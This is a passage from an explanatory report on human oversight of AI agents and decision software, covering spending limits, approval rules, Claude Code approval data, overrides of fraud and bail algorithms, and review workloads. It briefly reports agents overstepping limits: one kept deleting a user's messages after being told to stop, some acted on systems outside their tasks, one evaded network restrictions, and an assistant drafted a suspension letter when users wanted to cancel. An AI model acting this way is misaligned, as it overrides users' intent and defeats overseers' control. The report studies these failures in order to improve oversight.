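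Companies also have a legal reason to state limits openly. Under the American doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never allowed it. It is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents, but a company that does not disclose its €600 limit may find it harder to refuse to pay for a €3,000 ticket.

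The agent needs a weekly limit as well as a limit on each booking. If a fault makes it buy the same €400 ticket over and over, every purchase is below the €600 booking limit, but the weekly limit stops it after 15 tickets, even if nobody notices the fault. The software that enforces the limits has to reserve the money before each payment. Otherwise, when €500 is left, two €400 purchases that start at the same moment may both pass the check. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves the amount against both the single and the total limit, then issues a credential that works only once.

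Permissions can also last for different lengths of time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would receive access only when needed, for that task alone and, where appropriate, after a person had approved it. The travel agent could read calendars at any time but receive payment details for only one ticket at a time. This limit helps if somebody plants a false hotel listing that instructs the agent to pay a deposit, because an agent with a permanent card number might pay it.

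An expiry date ends permissions that people have forgotten about, and revocation lets them end permissions sooner if an agent misbehaves. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) provides for both in a credential that a human owner issues to an agent. Revocation takes effect at other services only when they learn of it. If the airline checks the agent's status once a day, the agent can keep buying tickets for up to a day after the manager cancels the grant. Tomašev and colleagues also want software to revoke access automatically when it detects suspicious behaviour. That would be useful at night, although a false alarm could leave an employee without a hotel room.

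The travel agent may pass hotel bookings to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues would let it hand over only the permissions that task requires. The hotel agent would get the dates, the city and €250, but no passport details. The €250 has to count toward the travel agent's own weekly limit of €6,000, so that it can't exceed the limit by delegating. They also suggest a separate permission for choosing other agents, since an agent that is good at booking travel may be poor at judging which agents to trust.

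According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research review, cryptography can prevent permissions from growing as agents pass them on, but it can't ensure that the first agent chose a sensible scope. Revoking an agent's authority should normally also revoke any authority it passed on, so that the hotel agent loses its authority when the travel agent does. One scheme in the review lets the hotel agent keep any access that another department has authorised independently.

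Supervision becomes harder as the chain of delegation gets longer. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the next one and send a signed report back up the chain. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is accurate, so the manager should also get confirmation directly from the hotel. An agent that starts copies of itself is also delegating, and the grant of authority should forbid such copying unless a person has approved it.

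### When the agent has to ask

The company could require approval for every action, for certain classes of action, whenever the agent is uncertain, or before anything irreversible. The table shows how many approvals each rule would require if the agent arranged ten trips a week. The numbers are invented but fairly realistic, and the chosen classes are spending money and sharing personal data.

| The agent's work in a week | Every action | By class | When uncertain | Before irreversible actions |
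|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching fares and reading calendars | 200 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Changing calendar entries | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Booking refundable hotel rooms | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buying refundable flights | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Buying non-refundable flights | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Sending passport details to airlines | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **255** | **25** | **8** | **11** |

If the manager spends two minutes on each request, approving every action takes her eight and a half hours a week, so she gains little by having the agent book the trips. Approving actions by class takes 50 minutes, approving only irreversible actions takes 22, and approving only when the agent is uncertain takes 16.

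Asking only when the agent is uncertain requires the fewest approvals, but it catches only the mistakes that the agent suspects. An agent that confidently confuses San José in Costa Rica with San Jose in California will buy the ticket without asking. The company can still use uncertainty alongside irreversibility, requiring approval when either applies. In this example, three of the eight uncertain actions are non-refundable flights, so the combined rule takes 16 approvals, or 32 minutes.

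Approving an agent's actions by class works only if software can recognise each action's class. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort agents' tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. On 100 unseen tools, many deliberately difficult, the model matched the human label for the main type of action 90% of the time, but matched the full set of labels only 69% of the time. If the software labels a tool only as "search" when it also reserves seats for a fee, a rule about spending will not apply to it.

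Irreversibility is probably the best single trigger for the travel agent, but someone has to keep the list of irreversible actions up to date. Many hotels stop giving refunds shortly before arrival, so a booking that is reversible on Monday may not be by Thursday. The rule also doesn't catch actions that are harmless individually but add up. Forty refundable rooms can tie up a lot of money, which is a reason to keep the weekly limit. For unforeseen cases, South and colleagues suggest sending the manager any request that the rules neither allow nor forbid.

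The company could instead ask the manager to approve each itinerary before the agent books any of it. Ten approvals a week would cover all 25 purchases and disclosures. She would also see the flight, hotel and meeting together, which makes a wrong city easier to notice than in a separate payment request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points within a task to confirming only at the end, but this preference doesn't show that they would catch more errors that way.

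The agent must then book what she approved. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which links a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. If the fare rises from €300 to €550 after the manager approves the itinerary, a permission tied to the original price no longer works and the agent has to ask again.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

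The most data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which can run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

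A controlled experiment provides better evidence. A research vendor hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The travel agent would send its manager 51 requests each working day if she had to approve everything.

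In "auto mode", a second AI model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six that it allowed, so if the testers had checked everything auto mode let through, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. People might pay more attention to each request if they saw only a few, but the experiment did not test this.

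Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since customers get more work from an agent that does not stop. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is safer than constant approval requests, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

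Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the users and their work may differ between modes, and because a model graded the harm.

Yan's result for automated review was less favourable. In her experiment, 113 people who were not software professionals each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information.

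The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. The group with rules also blocked the smallest share of the excessive actions, about 40%. That was roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer.

People in this group made few decisions in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 when the agent asked. The three designs varied in several ways, so Yan cannot say which feature caused the difference. Still, the travel company should probably decide now that its agent may never open the payroll, rather than have the manager consider it each time.

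In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were different, but how often bad actions appeared may explain much of the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were excessive, so participants had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to supervising an agent that usually behaves well.

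Many users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems it analyses. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and the request gave too little information in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

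Experienced users may approve more of an agent's actions automatically and still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (periods from when Claude starts working until it stops) in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

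That is plausible, but few of the interruptions seem to have been about preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting also works better for code than for travel, because a programmer can usually reverse an edit, but an office manager who interrupts a second after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket is too late.

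Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Uncertainty therefore seems to prompt Claude to stop, at least to some extent, although Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

The same research covered nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, of which 0.8% were judged irreversible. If that figure is typical, asking before irreversible actions would interrupt people less than once per hundred actions. But Claude did the judging, and nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. In the travel example, the figure is about 4%.

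Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes. Its evidence supports this, but not dropping approval altogether. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

### Written limits and technical limits

A company can set a written limit by telling its agent never to spend more than €600 on a booking, or a technical limit by giving the agent a card that the bank declines above €600. The written limit works only if the agent follows it, while the technical limit works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or someone tricks it into ignoring them.

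Written limits can fail. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. During tests in 2026, AI agents also acted on outside computer systems that their tasks did not cover. These cases do not show how often agents ignore instructions, but they are reason enough not to rely on an instruction alone where a single breach would be serious.

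Technical limits can also have gaps. In September 2026, for example, network restrictions failed to keep OpenAI's agent offline. People also make the limits too loose. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. An automated reviewer such as auto mode is a technical limit that depends on a model's judgement, so it will sometimes allow an action it should block.

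Existing products do not always let users set firm limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve of the proposals enforced permissions without relying on an AI's judgement, but none of those twelve both defined its rules precisely and required little effort from the user. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent permission requests or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode in May and June 2026.

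South and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of limit. The manager writes in ordinary language what the agent may do, and a language model translates this into precise rules about accounts, files and websites. The model might mistranslate "our staff" as everyone in the company directory, including contractors whose travel the company does not pay for, but the manager can see and correct such errors before the rules take effect. Ordinary software can then enforce the corrected rules.

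Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The travel agent needs to be able to pay for tickets, but it doesn't need access to payroll or email. Some instructions, such as "choose a hotel near the meeting", can't be enforced by a bank or any other technical control, so the company has to rely on the agent's judgement. A badly chosen hotel usually costs the company a taxi fare.

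## Letting decision-makers adjust an AI's outputs

In many jobs, people can change an AI's outputs, not just approve or reject them as an office manager usually does with a trip proposed by an AI travel agent. The organisation has to decide how much they may change. Suppose a city council uses software to score each new housing benefit claim for fraud risk. The software flags the highest-scoring claims, and the council withholds payment on them until an officer has investigated.

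### Three kinds of tuning

An officer who has seen the tenancy agreement can override the software by dismissing a flag, which changes the result for one claimant. The council can also move the threshold, which is the score above which the software flags a claim, or change how much a fact such as a recent move counts towards the score. Either change affects every later claimant. An engineer can retrain the software on newer claims or, if it is a language model, rewrite its instructions. This also affects every later claimant, but nobody can tell how until they have tested the new version.

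| Kind of tuning | Who should hold the power | What that person should see first |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding one result | The officer who handles the claim | The claimant's file |
| Moving a threshold or weight | The head of the benefits office, who answers to the councillors | Frauds caught and people wrongly flagged at each setting |
| Changing instructions or training | An engineer makes the change, but the head of the office approves it | Results of the old and new versions on the same past claims |

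Officers should not set the threshold, because an officer with a backlog has a reason to raise it. The supplier should not set it either, but its default may stay in place for years if nobody at the council realises it can be changed.

People can use one power to achieve the effect of another. An officer who dismisses every flag with a score below 0.7 raises the threshold for her own claimants. An engineer who adds "be careful with public money" to a language model's instructions probably lowers the threshold for everyone, by an unknown amount.

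Retraining can have the same effect. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) found this with language models that decide which carers a home-care scheduler should contact. The researchers trained a small model on a larger one's decisions, then had a professional scheduler judge 192 cases blind. The small model's rate of wrong rejections was 2.4%, against 9.8% for the decisions it would replace, but its rate of wrong approvals was 27.3%, against 19.9%. It was more accurate overall but more permissive, as if someone had loosened a threshold. The increase in wrong approvals had not shown up when the researchers compared the small model only with the larger model's decisions. The exact figures may reflect the standards of the one scheduler who took part, but the council should still have people judge a sample of claims before it accepts a retrained version.

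### Setting a threshold

Suppose the council receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and can choose between two settings.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 150 | 300 | 150 more |
| Frauds caught | 80 | 95 | 15 more |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 5 | 15 fewer |
| Honest people wrongly flagged | 70 | 205 | 135 more |

The looser setting catches 15 more frauds and wrongly flags 135 more people. Decision-makers therefore have to judge whether catching one more fraud is worth wrongly flagging nine more people.

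Averages can hide this. At the looser setting, the software wrongly flags about two people for every fraud it catches, but that average includes the 80 frauds the strict setting would have caught anyway.

If the average fraud costs the council €5,000 and an investigation costs €200, the looser setting saves €75,000 and costs €30,000. The net gain is €45,000, or about €333 for each of the 135 people. If waiting three weeks for rent money harms an honest family by more than that, the council should keep the strict setting. An engineer can produce the table, but has no special authority to decide how much weight that harm deserves. The councillors, or someone who answers to them, should make that policy choice in public.

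They should also ask who the 135 people are. If irregular income raises the score, most of them may be on casual contracts. And they need to know who will carry out the 150 extra investigations, because without more officers the looser setting mainly lengthens the queue.

The threshold matters even when a person decides every case. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) writes in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice can probably expect more blame if the release goes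 wrong. Whoever sets the score at which "release" becomes "detain" therefore also decides some of the cases.

### Whether people use a model they can adjust

One argument for letting people adjust a machine's output is that they may otherwise refuse to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this by asking people to predict how high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more money for greater accuracy.

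In a laboratory study with 288 people, only 32% of those who could not change a model's forecasts chose to use them. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

An online study with 816 people then varied how much participants could adjust the model's outputs. Of those who could not adjust them, 47% chose to use the model. The share rose to 71% with a limit of either 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% with a limit of 2. People wanted some control, but the amount made little difference to their choice.

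Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors because more of them used it, not because of their adjustments. In a third study, people limited to small adjustments in the first round made better forecasts in the second round than people who had adjusted freely.

This argument for overrides applies when people can ignore the machine, as a shop manager can ignore a sales forecast. If the council already requires officers to investigate every flag, it gains less by letting them adjust the scores slightly. The participants were also mostly online workers and young people in a university laboratory. Professionals who have to answer for their decisions may care more about how much they can adjust the outputs.

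### Whether overrides improve decisions

The best field evidence concerns older scoring tools, so it is more useful for understanding people than for judging today's AI.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, for example, counted as an exception. People hired with the test stayed in the job longer than those hired without it. But among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6–7% shorter stay.

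In the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output, which suggests that managers were not giving up some loyalty for more talent. Hoffman and colleagues also compared yellow applicants hired as exceptions with green applicants whom the same manager passed over and the firm hired later. The yellow applicants did not stay longer, as they should have if the managers had information that the test did not capture. The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If a manager hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer, the manager would appear to have overruled the test.

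It is harder to tell whether someone who overrides a machine has better judgement or just prefers a different threshold. Suppose the council's software flags 150 people for fraud and an officer dismisses 50 of the flags. Fewer honest people are now under suspicion, but a higher threshold would have achieved that too. The council should compare her remaining 100 flags with the software's 100 highest scores. If 65 of the software's 100 are frauds, she has shown better judgement only if more than 65 of hers are.

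- If her 100 flags include 72 frauds, she knows something that the software does not.
- If they include 60, the council would do better to raise the threshold and give her other work.
- If they include 53, she has done no better than someone who dismisses flags at random.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention. The law gave the judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, so Angelova and colleagues could compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

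Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To address this, the researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. They extrapolated from these cases to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone below that score.

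At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance.

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify that 10% so that only they could override, even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each. The better judges had similar backgrounds to the others, except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The council would have the same problem ranking its officers, and would need years of data to do it.

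The judges had little opportunity to learn information that the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect there. Software gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Call workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough.

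After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data, often a zero in place of a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. After a visit, the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

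Call workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the software wrongly marked a report as one they could drop only with a supervisor's approval, they still investigated it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that mark. Some families may therefore have had a visit because of the fault.

The bail study measured overrides of an algorithm that was working normally, while the child-welfare study looked at what people did when an algorithm malfunctioned. Overrides may do some harm when the software works and prevent much more when it fails. The council would need to estimate both effects before removing the power to override.

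Other research is mixed. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) cites a review that found 53 articles comparing people alone, an algorithm alone and people with an algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them. However, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive but not conclusive evidence that college students did better because advisers used their own judgement alongside an algorithm.

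### Overriding a language model

Fraud software produces a number, and an officer can replace the result. A language model may produce a letter or a plan, which people usually change by telling the model what they want, but the model may not follow the instruction. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, ran an experiment with 360 participants. Some wanted to cancel an arrangement, but the assistant drew on earlier conversation and gave them a letter that only suspended it. In that group, 75% sent the letter, including 11 people who said their final intention was to cancel. When the assistant objected openly instead, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent did what they had asked.

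A person's override should not depend on the model she is correcting. If a council officer tells an AI assistant to approve a claim and it drafts a request for more documents instead, she may send the request without noticing. The council can avoid this by having her enter her decision in a separate field and having ordinary software carry it out. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly argue that a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis needs a way to change it, and that the change must take effect.

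*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a more restrictive design for calculating prices. A language model interprets written policies as decision trees, and an operator can correct its work at three levels. She can choose a different branch if the model misread a condition, choose a different tree if two policies overlap, or correct inputs such as the items in an itinerary. For branches and trees, she chooses among options the system has prepared instead of typing in a price. Each override therefore records what kind of mistake she thought the model had made, which a "dismiss" button would not do.

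The system also logs these overrides next to the model's original outputs so that developers can use them to improve the model. This is sensible, but training on overrides can spread individual habits to everyone. If three officers routinely dismiss flags on homeowners and the council retrains its software on their decisions, the software may stop flagging homeowners. Whoever approves changes to training should check the overrides first, and preferably use only those from cases whose outcome the council knows.

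Better explanations might help people judge when to disagree with a model. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, with the help of a language model's explanation. They were right 63.7% of the time when the researchers had trained the explanations on human decisions, compared with 55.1% for the best alternative. For setting rules, it would be more useful to follow thousands of real overrides of a language model to their outcomes, as the bail study did for a simpler tool.

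### What makes an override helpful

The best reason to override a system is information that the system lacks. The Allegheny call workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, which showed the correct history. They had also learned the job before the software was in use, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether newer staff would do as well. In a survey of the bail judges, the better ones gave more importance to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The others gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues also cite research in which an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information. A hospital that shows its radiologists only the film and the software's score therefore gives them little basis for disagreeing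 with the software.

An officer can make things worse by counting a fact that the software has already counted. For example, she might treat a recent move as a further reason for suspicion when it has already raised the score. The council can reduce this risk by listing the software's inputs next to each flag, so that she can see whether her reason is new.

Officers also need feedback. When an officer dismisses a flag, nobody investigates, so she never learns whether the claim was fraudulent. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) reports that whether people accept a machine's advice depends largely on how confident they are in their own decisions. Without feedback, an officer can be very confident and often wrong. The council could investigate a random tenth of the dismissed flags. For an officer who dismisses 50 a month, that would give 60 results a year. This is enough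 to distinguish an officer who is wrong 40% of the time from one who is wrong 10% of the time, but not enough to distinguish 15% from 10%.

Occasional dramatic news is a poor substitute for regular feedback on one's own decisions. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker bail judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. Angelova and colleagues detected no resulting change in misconduct. An officer who has just read about a large benefit fraud may similarly stop dismissing flags for a while. A monthly count of her own results would be a better guide.

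Overrides can also make decisions less consistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. In Allegheny County, however, staff seemed as willing to follow the software for black families as for white families.

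The council can test consistency by giving two officers the same 20 flags without telling them that they are reviewing the same ones. If they disagree about eight, a claimant's result depends heavily on who opens the file. But officers who agree can both be wrong, because they may share a prejudice. Software can be consistently wrong too, for example by flagging everyone on a casual contract.

### Rules for overrides

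Free overrides let an officer change any result without asking anyone. They are quick and let her deal with faults that nobody foresaw. They make most sense when she has information that the software lacks and soon learns how her decisions turn out. The hiring managers also had this freedom, and on average those who relied more on their own judgement did worse.

A council can instead limit the size or number of overrides, for example by letting each officer dismiss 20 flags a month. This encourages her to save overrides for the cases where she has the best reasons, and the forecasting experiments suggest that people accept tight limits surprisingly well. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work in which a firm sometimes does best by capping the exceptions its managers may make. A cap works badly when the software breaks down, because that is when officers need the most overrides.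 If an officer reaches her limit in the first week, someone should check the software before telling her to stop. The EU AI Act also requires that overseers of high-risk systems can reverse an output, so for those systems, reaching the limit should trigger a second opinion rather than end the officer's power to override.

Requiring a written reason makes overrides easier to evaluate. After a year, a council may find that overrides marked "saw the tenancy agreement" were nearly always right and those marked "seemed honest" were often wrong. But if an officer has to explain her decision only when she disagrees with the AI, agreeing takes less effort.

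Extra scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. The council can reduce the pressure to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the officer accepted the flag.

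Having a second person review overrides can be worth the time when mistaken overrides do serious harm. Suppose an officer wants to dismiss 50 flags, 40 on honest people and 10 on frauds. If a colleague must agree to each dismissal, and she agrees with 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the mistaken ones, the council clears 32 honest people and three frauds. That is almost 11 honest people for every fraud, compared with four without her review.

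Which rule is better depends on how the council weighed caught frauds against wrong flags when it set the threshold. If it considers one fraud caught to be worth five wrong flags, the officer's dismissals alone do more harm than good, since 40 is less than 5 × 10. With a second reader, they do more good than harm, since 32 is more than 5 × 3. The second reader should read each file before she sees the officer's reasons, or she will probably agree too often. She also has to read all 50 files, and her refusals leave eight honest people under investigation.

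Requiring approval does not necessarily stop overrides or make them fair. Allegheny's call workers left about a third of the highest-risk reports uninvestigated, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time. In the bail study, the officials who prepared reports for the judges also needed a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the algorithm, and nearly all the departures they recommended were toward harsher treatment. The council should therefore count dismissed flags separately from unflagged claims that officers decide to investigate. It may want a second reader for the unflagged claims, since an officer's prejudice could otherwise put an honest claimant under investigation.

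Some results should have no override. If the council investigates a few unflagged claims at random to check how many frauds the software misses, no officer should be able to remove a claim from that sample. She would tend to remove people she trusted, and the council would not learn whether she was right to trust them. Forbidding overrides is also reasonable when officers have no information the software lacks and their decisions have proved no better than chance. Even then, an officer needs a way to pause the software and report a problem, because she may notice before the engineers do if, for example, it starts flagging every claim from one street.

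## Testing whether human review works

Good rules for approvals and overrides don't guarantee that anyone checks the cases. Suppose a bank uses software to recommend whether to grant each loan, and a loan officer must confirm the recommendation before the applicant gets an answer. If she confirms every recommendation, she may have checked them all carefully or not at all. To find out, the bank has to test what she does when the software is wrong.

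### What a real sign-off requires

Li and colleagues argue that a sign-off is a formality unless the signer can really control the system. She must understand it and have enough time and the power to act. She may also need some evidence from outside the system's own record.

The loan officer understands the software if she knows which facts it uses and where it tends to go wrong, for example with people who have just changed jobs. She also needs time to open the file and the authority to reject a recommendation without asking the sales manager first or losing a bonus. Finally, she needs the applicant's bank statements, because if the software has misread a salary of €2,100 as €1,200, nothing in its summary will look odd.

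Li and colleagues describe a similar failure. The Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

### How many cases one person can review

Before it hires anyone, the bank can calculate whether officers will have enough time to review each application. One officer with seven hours a day for 400 applications has 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the work takes 40 hours a day, and the bank needs at least six officers, without allowing for absences. It should measure how long a proper check takes by timing careful officers on real files.

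If the bank has only one officer, she can check 70 applications a day properly or all 400 quickly. Suppose eight of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and she catches 90% of errors when she spends six minutes on each application but only 30% when she spends 63 seconds. If she hurries through all 400, she catches 2.4 errors on average. If she checks 70 at random, she catches about 1.3, because most of the errors are among the 330 she doesn't check. If somebody can pick out the riskiest 70 and these include five of the errors, she catches 4.5 on average.

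Reviewing a random sample is therefore a good way to measure how often the software is wrong, but it does little to stop the mistakes. The bank also has to admit that nobody reviews the other 330. Under the EU's data protection law, those decisions are probably fully automated and so need their own legal basis.

### What happened when output doubled

Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a package of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

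The company roughly reached the goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
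| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with human comments rose from roughly 39 to 65. The typical reviewer still wrote only about three reviews with comments a month, but her approvals without comments roughly doubled.

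The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but these measures count only problems that somebody noticed fairly soon, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality but not slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

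The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects, so its gain in output is probably near the upper end of what others can expect. The review problem may be more common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers who review AI-assisted code, found that heavy review loads can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Its survey found no link between using AI reviewers and having less difficulty keeping up.

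Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the median gap in review rates between these and AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. But the review rate was below 30% among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators".

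He and colleagues recommend that companies that set a target for output also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly. They also want companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, because otherwise reviewers decide this themselves by approving whatever they have no time to read.

### When the advice is wrong

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a wrong answer because a machine suggested it. The easiest way to study this tendency, called automation bias, is to give people advice that contains deliberate errors.

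In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received sound suggestions for every case, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

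That figure averages over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on average on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

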